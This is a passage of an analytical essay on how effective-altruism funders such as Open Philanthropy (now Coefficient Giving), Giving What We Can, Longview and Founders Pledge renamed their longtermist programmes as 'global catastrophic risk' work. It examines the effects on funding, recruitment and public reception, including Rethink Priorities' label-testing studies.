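The assets fell by about half during 2022, then recovered about half of the loss. This affected the two sides of the organisation unequally. A funder with less money has to raise its bar, the least good per dollar it will accept. Berger thought most of the health projects were close to the bar, so a small rise would exclude many of them. Some projects on catastrophic risk were far above the bar and others far below it, so the same rise would exclude few. A fall in assets could therefore shift the balance of funding towards catastrophic risk without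 any change in name or opinion.

The collapse of FTX had a larger effect. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had set up the Future Fund, which mainly supported work on global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy had expected the fund to give away tens of billions of dollars eventually. The collapse led Open Philanthropy to cut its forecast of the field's future funding by more than half.

Berger explained why this made each remaining dollar more valuable. Where it lacks clear data, the funder assumes that the benefit of spending grows with the logarithm of the total. If a field spends F dollars in total, the benefit of one more dollar is proportional to 1/F. Halving F doubles the value of the next dollar, because it can go to one of the best projects that lost their funding. On this assumption, the funder had good reason to give more to the field, whatever it was called.

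ChatGPT's release in November 2022 then made AI a subject of everyday news and legislation. Berger thought this brought the risks more attention, but he still saw little money from other philanthropists. He also thought governments had become much more willing to act.

After weighing all this, the funder aimed to roughly double its spending on global catastrophic risks over the next few years if it could find good enough projects. It kept the higher bar it had set for such grants after FTX collapsed. It didn't give the name as a reason for the increase, and it mentioned the renaming only in a footnote to the review.

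The timing of the renaming doesn't suggest a large effect either. The funder's grants in this area grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, before the renaming, and hadn't yet increased much more in 2023, the year it happened. The number of staff only doubled while the grants grew sevenfold, so a shortage of people to assess proposals probably limited spending more than the name did.

The name's effect on recruitment is harder to judge. In late 2023 Open Philanthropy advertised more than 20 positions "across our Global Catastrophic Risks portfolio", and it later expected to hire between ten and fifteen people. Some applicants may have been more comfortable with that name than with "longtermism". But AI risk had become front-page news that year and many projects had lost their FTX money, both of which would have brought in more applicants under either name.

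### Reputation and effective altruism

The stated reason for dropping "longtermism" was accuracy, but Berger was also worried about reputation. He planned to think about how the funder could be a little more independent of effective altruism, which he described as "a community and brand that we can't — and don't want to — control".

Berger had a recent example of how reputational damage spreads. The funder had helped to buy Wytham Abbey, an event space near Oxford, for workshops and conferences of people working on catastrophic risks. Critics could mock it as an "effective altruist castle", and Berger wrote that the purchase had harmed the reputations of many people who had no part in the decision. He regretted not objecting to it. The grant harmed these people because they shared the name "effective altruism", and outsiders saw everyone under that name as one group.

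A new name is unlikely to remove a connection with effective altruism while the grants continue. When Coefficient Giving announced its new name in a forum post in November 2025, it answered "Nope" to its own question about whether its relationship with effective altruism would change, and said it would keep funding organisations that help the community grow. Journalists can find the connection in minutes by looking up the grants, although students who see only a fellowship advertisement may never learn of it.

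### The renamings of 2025

Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (15 October 2025) explained why the funder had dropped "risks" from its AI programme's name. Some people had concluded from the old name that it opposed AI development or technological progress in general. The funder also wanted a name that covered work on the benefits of AI, although the vast majority of its AI grants would still go towards preventing catastrophe. It did not stop funding any area or change how it assessed proposals.

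In a version for readers of LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, Open Philanthropy added that it still found human extinction through a loss of control over AI "scarily plausible". But it was also interested in the kind of projects MacAskill had recommended, which would improve the future if humanity survives, and it didn't want the programme's name to suggest that such work was out of scope.

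Staff could have stretched the old name to cover work on the benefits of AI. They noted that one could describe such work as "mitigating the risk of humanity missing the highest-upside outcomes", but they preferred a name that applicants would understand without this explanation. A researcher with a plan for using AI to speed up medicine would have been unlikely to look for funding under "potential risks". The choice of name plausibly affects which proposals arrive, but the funder was already interested in this work before it changed the name.

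A month later the whole organisation changed its name from Open Philanthropy to Coefficient Giving. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that outsiders still treated it as the staff of Good Ventures, one couple's foundation, although it had begun to raise money from many donors. People also confused it with better-known organisations. Journalists had come to meetings thinking it was part of OpenAI, and some applicants thought they were dealing with the Open Society Foundations. In mathematics a coefficient multiplies the term beside it, and the funder hopes to multiply the effect of its donors' money. Some forum readers found the word clunky.

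The capacity-building team's work now comes under two funds, one for AI and one called Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities. Coefficient Giving said that the team's members and structure "haven't changed", and that their work hadn't either. This is direct evidence against a simple version of the claim that names affect recruitment and funding. However, the funder was describing itself, and it made the statement on the day of the change, before it could know who would apply in later years.

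The grant totals show how misleading the headings can be. These are the figures that the funder gave for three of them:

| Heading | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, by May 2025 | More than 1,270 | More than $440 million |
| Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities, after the reorganisation | More than 250 | More than $400 million |
| Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness | More than 140 | More than $260 million |

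The figures for the new fund come from Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, and those for biosecurity from a copy of the funder's page on Longterm Wiki. The number of grants falls by four-fifths between the first two rows because the funder redrew its categories. That is a drop of about 1,000 grants but only about $40 million, so either the grants that moved elsewhere were small, at around $40,000 each, or large ones moved in from other programmes. Any total "for global catastrophic risk" therefore depends on which year's categories it is based on.

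Names could matter more since November 2025, when Coefficient Giving's programmes became funds that outside donors can join. When nearly all the money came from Good Ventures, staff could recommend moving it between programmes if they found better projects elsewhere. They can't do this with money from a donor who joins only the AI fund. Coefficient Giving accepts that donors' choices may divide the money somewhat differently from the way it thinks best. If donors find AI easier to understand than "opportunities", the AI fund will grow faster, even if staff think the two funds deserve equal growth.

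### Giving What We Can's change of cause

Giving What We Can, a charity whose members pledge part of their income, recommends where donors should give. It has renamed one of its cause areas from "creating a better future" to "reducing global catastrophic risks".

Critics saw this as part of a wider retreat from longtermism, and suspected that organisations were trying to protect their image. They thought it would affect the movement's priorities as well as its language. One of the charity's researchers replied that the change "really was not based on PR". He agreed that a move away from longtermism would affect priorities, and said he personally found the apparent trend disappointing.

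He explained that donors with different values can support the same cause. One may want to prevent extinction for the sake of future generations, while another may think catastrophes in the next few decades are likely enough to justify spending money to protect people alive today. The charity wanted a heading that included both kinds of donor, but was still willing to recommend projects that make sense only to a longtermist.

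This is a better reason than image, but it still concerns how donors will understand a name. The language of risk also has a drawback that the researcher's reply doesn't address. "Creating a better future" clearly includes attempts to improve a future in which no catastrophe happens, whereas "reducing global catastrophic risks" includes them only if a disappointing future counts as a catastrophe, as it does for Bostrom in some cases. Giving What We Can adopted the language of risk, while Open Philanthropy later removed it from its AI programme, partly to make room for such attempts.

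A fund connected with the charity changed in a similar way. In 2023 Giving What We Can said the Longtermism Fund aimed to reduce existential and catastrophic risks and to promote, improve and implement "key longtermist ideas". Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, chose the grants. The fund is now called the Emerging Challenges Fund, and Longview describes its focus as global catastrophic risks from emerging technology such as AI. Under the old description, the fund was an obvious place for a philosopher who wanted to develop longtermism itself to apply, but it no longer is. Longview changed the name and the description together, so it is impossible to say which led to the other.

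Giving What We Can has also stopped managing the fund's communications. The researcher said it did so to evaluate Longview's grants more independently, not because of the brand.

### Two funds with the same term

Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, runs a Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. It and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund both accept donations from the public, and both describe their aim as reducing global catastrophic risks. They have spent the money differently:

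| | Founders Pledge's fund | Longview's fund |
|---|---|---|
| Main focus | Tension between the great powers | New technology, especially AI |
| Contributions in 2025 | $8.25 million | $1.5 million from 2,171 donors |
| Grants described for 2025 | 10, worth $1.68 million | 6 |
| Typical projects | Unofficial talks between American, Chinese and Russian experts; research on how to end a nuclear war | AI policy in the United States and Europe; tests of what AI systems can do |

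The largest grant in Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* (2025) was $400,000 for research on how to stop a nuclear war after it has begun. Another $250,000 went towards talks on nuclear weapons among American, Russian and Chinese experts. Founders Pledge says it takes an "all-hazards approach", while many other funds support only AI, only biology or only one region.

In practice, the fund's grants cover a fairly narrow range of hazards. AI was a central subject of seven of the ten grants, and those seven received about 59 per cent of the money. The other three were mainly about nuclear weapons. None was about volcanoes, asteroids or the food supply. The fund is distinctive for its focus on diplomacy, which a donor could not have guessed from its name. More than half of the money went to diplomacy.

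Both organisations support work on nuclear risk, despite the difference between their portfolios. Longview has a separate fund for nuclear weapons policy, open to large donors. Longview and Founders Pledge also helped to start a consortium of funders on nuclear risk in 2025, which received nearly 500 applications in its first round and chose 12 projects, worth $5.44 million. Longview divides its work between more funds than Founders Pledge does, so its broad fund can be mostly about AI.

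About three-quarters of the money Founders Pledge's fund has ever received arrived in 2025. The fund's name hadn't changed, so something else must explain the increase. By early December the fund held $7.46 million, more than four times what it had granted that year. This fund's grantmaking, at least, seems to be limited more by the work of finding and assessing projects than by a lack of donations.

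### Experiments on public reactions

Experiments can separate the effect of a name from the effects of events around it. In April 2024 Open Philanthropy gave the research organisation Rethink Priorities $88,240 to test how the public responds to labels such as "effective altruism" and "longtermism", according to Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities — Effective Altruism Brand Strategy Research*. The money came from Open Philanthropy's capacity-building programme, which had already dropped both terms from its own name. *Experiments to test EA longtermist framings and branding*, a proposal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, shows that smaller donors had already paid for part of the work.

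Rethink Priorities ran three pilot studies, all with a seven-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal", and weighted the answers to match the national population.

In the first study, about 1,400 American adults rated descriptions of eight causes. For each cause, the researchers randomly assigned people to read a mild description or a more controversial one. The mild description for pandemics was about strengthening health systems, and the controversial one was about disasters that "could threaten the destruction of humanity". People liked the two equally. For most other causes, they liked the controversial description less, especially for factory farming and the welfare of possible conscious machines. Mentioning the end of humanity doesn't always put people off, though recent experience of COVID-19 may have made pandemics a special case.

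The second study tested names directly on about 2,100 American adults, split into three groups that saw only terms, only descriptions, or both. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did well as a bare term, just behind "effective giving" and "high impact giving". "Existential security" did rather badly and "longtermism" worse. Most terms scored lower without a description because more people answered neutrally, probably not knowing what the terms meant.

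This study gave "global catastrophic risk reduction" and "existential risk reduction" the same description, a field that tries to reduce risks from pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and dangerous technology. In the group shown both terms and descriptions, each person saw this description under one of the two names, chosen at random, so any difference in ratings would be due to the name. Rethink Priorities did not list such a difference among its findings. However, at most about 355 people saw each version, and the researchers warned that they could reliably detect only fairly large differences with their samples.

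An earlier round of tests by the same organisation did find a difference. A comment on the forum post *Long-termism vs existential risk* reports that "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did a fair amount better than "existential risk". The two results are compatible. People who see only a name have to guess what it means, and "existential" may sound like a question about the meaning of life. The name matters less once they have read a description.

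For the third study, about 1,200 British adults saw names and descriptions together. Rethink Priorities published average ratings for four of the labels, along with the estimated chance that a person would rate "AI safety" above each of the others, where 50 per cent would mean no preference:

| Label | Average rating out of 7 | Chance of rating "AI safety" higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | |
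| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

The gap between "longtermism" and the rest is large. If the ratings roughly followed bell curves of equal width, 78 per cent would correspond to a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.4 for "effective giving". Still, longtermism's average rating of 4.75 was above the midpoint of 4, so people in the study mildly liked it on average. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" also came top when people chose a subject to learn more about, with "AI safety" close behind.

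Part of this gap is probably due to the descriptions. The one for longtermism was abstract and referred to effects "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away", while the one for global catastrophic risk named concrete dangers. Each person also rated several labels, which encourages comparison, whereas people outside a study usually see only one name at a time.

The results show that intuition about names is unreliable. Before publishing them, the researchers invited people to bet on six of the comparisons on a prediction website, and the majority was wrong on four. For example, bettors expected British respondents to prefer "effective altruism" to "global catastrophic risk reduction", but the respondents preferred the latter.

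These ratings are weak evidence of how a name affects recruitment. The field employs very few people, and most of them have unusual interests. If one person in 10,000 might join, the average rating is almost no guide to what that person thinks, and they may like "longtermism" because it makes a strong claim. A name that everybody finds pleasant could recruit fewer people than one that most people ignore and a few find exciting. Rethink Priorities found that younger people, who are the most likely recruits, liked longtermism more than older people did but still rated it below the other labels. Rethink Priorities also planned to show people realistic advertisements with different names and measure how many would sign up to a mailing list, which would be much better evidence.

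Later studies have focused more on wording than on names. Rethink Priorities tested phrases for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main website. Messages containing "doing good better", a slogan long associated with the movement, did consistently worse than messages without it, and a second study found the same. The centre used results from this research when it revised the website's landing page. In 2025 the researchers were planning to compare effective altruism with AI safety in more detail.

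For campaigns aimed at the general public, the choice between "existential" and "global catastrophic" may matter less than whether to lead with catastrophe at all. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that campaigners should emphasise everyday harms from AI to jobs, relationships and mental health, because public concern about these would create political demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks. This would be a poor way to recruit specialists in nuclear winter, who may respond to different language than voters do.

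### Whether work across the risks has a home

Seth Baum's experience at GCRI is the best evidence on whether a broad name helps attract support for broad work. In the institute's report for 2024, he wrote that it had faced "a siloed environment more interested in targeted work on specific risks".

Much earlier, in GiveWell's *A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013* (2013), Baum had said that there was little work across the risks, on questions such as which ones should receive the most resources. He added that it wasn't yet clear whether more such research would be worthwhile, but that it was worth trying in order to find out. A funder could reasonably have taken this uncertainty as a reason to wait.

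Other people's accounts partly support him. Shulman told GiveWell in 2013 that the Future of Humanity Institute reliably received academic grants, but often had to move its work towards the funders' interests to get them. Twelve years later, Founders Pledge described the same pattern in its remark about funds that support only AI or only biology, although it has an interest in presenting its own fund as unusual.

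Coefficient Giving now has a fund for work on global catastrophic risks that its AI and biosecurity funds don't cover, including "cross-cutting and foundational work". The fund has made more than $400 million in grants, so it is hard to argue that such work has no funder. But much of the money supports training, career advice and community building, which can help with several risks without anyone being paid to compare them. Coefficient Giving also says that its work on catastrophic risk focuses mainly on AI and bioengineering. The older capacity-building programme also paid for work on single risks, despite its broad name. Longterm Wiki's *ERA* lists a grant of about $2.3 million in 2025 for two fellowship programmes and a conference on the risks of AI.

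Baum's institute had "global catastrophic risk" in its name from 2011, but its listed grants fell and its core team shrank to one after the field's largest funder adopted the same term in 2023. Its largest earlier grants had been for work on AI. The kind of work funders wanted to pay for therefore seems to have mattered much more than the name that they or the institute used.

This doesn't prove that funders neglected good work covering many risks, because they may have doubted the institute in particular. The Future of Humanity Institute had raised far more money for research that also covered many risks. A funder could test this more fairly by inviting proposals that compare at least two risks and judging them separately from proposals about one. If good applications arrived, the lack of a suitable budget would have been part of the problem. If few did, the field would be short of people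 or ideas, which another change of name would not fix.
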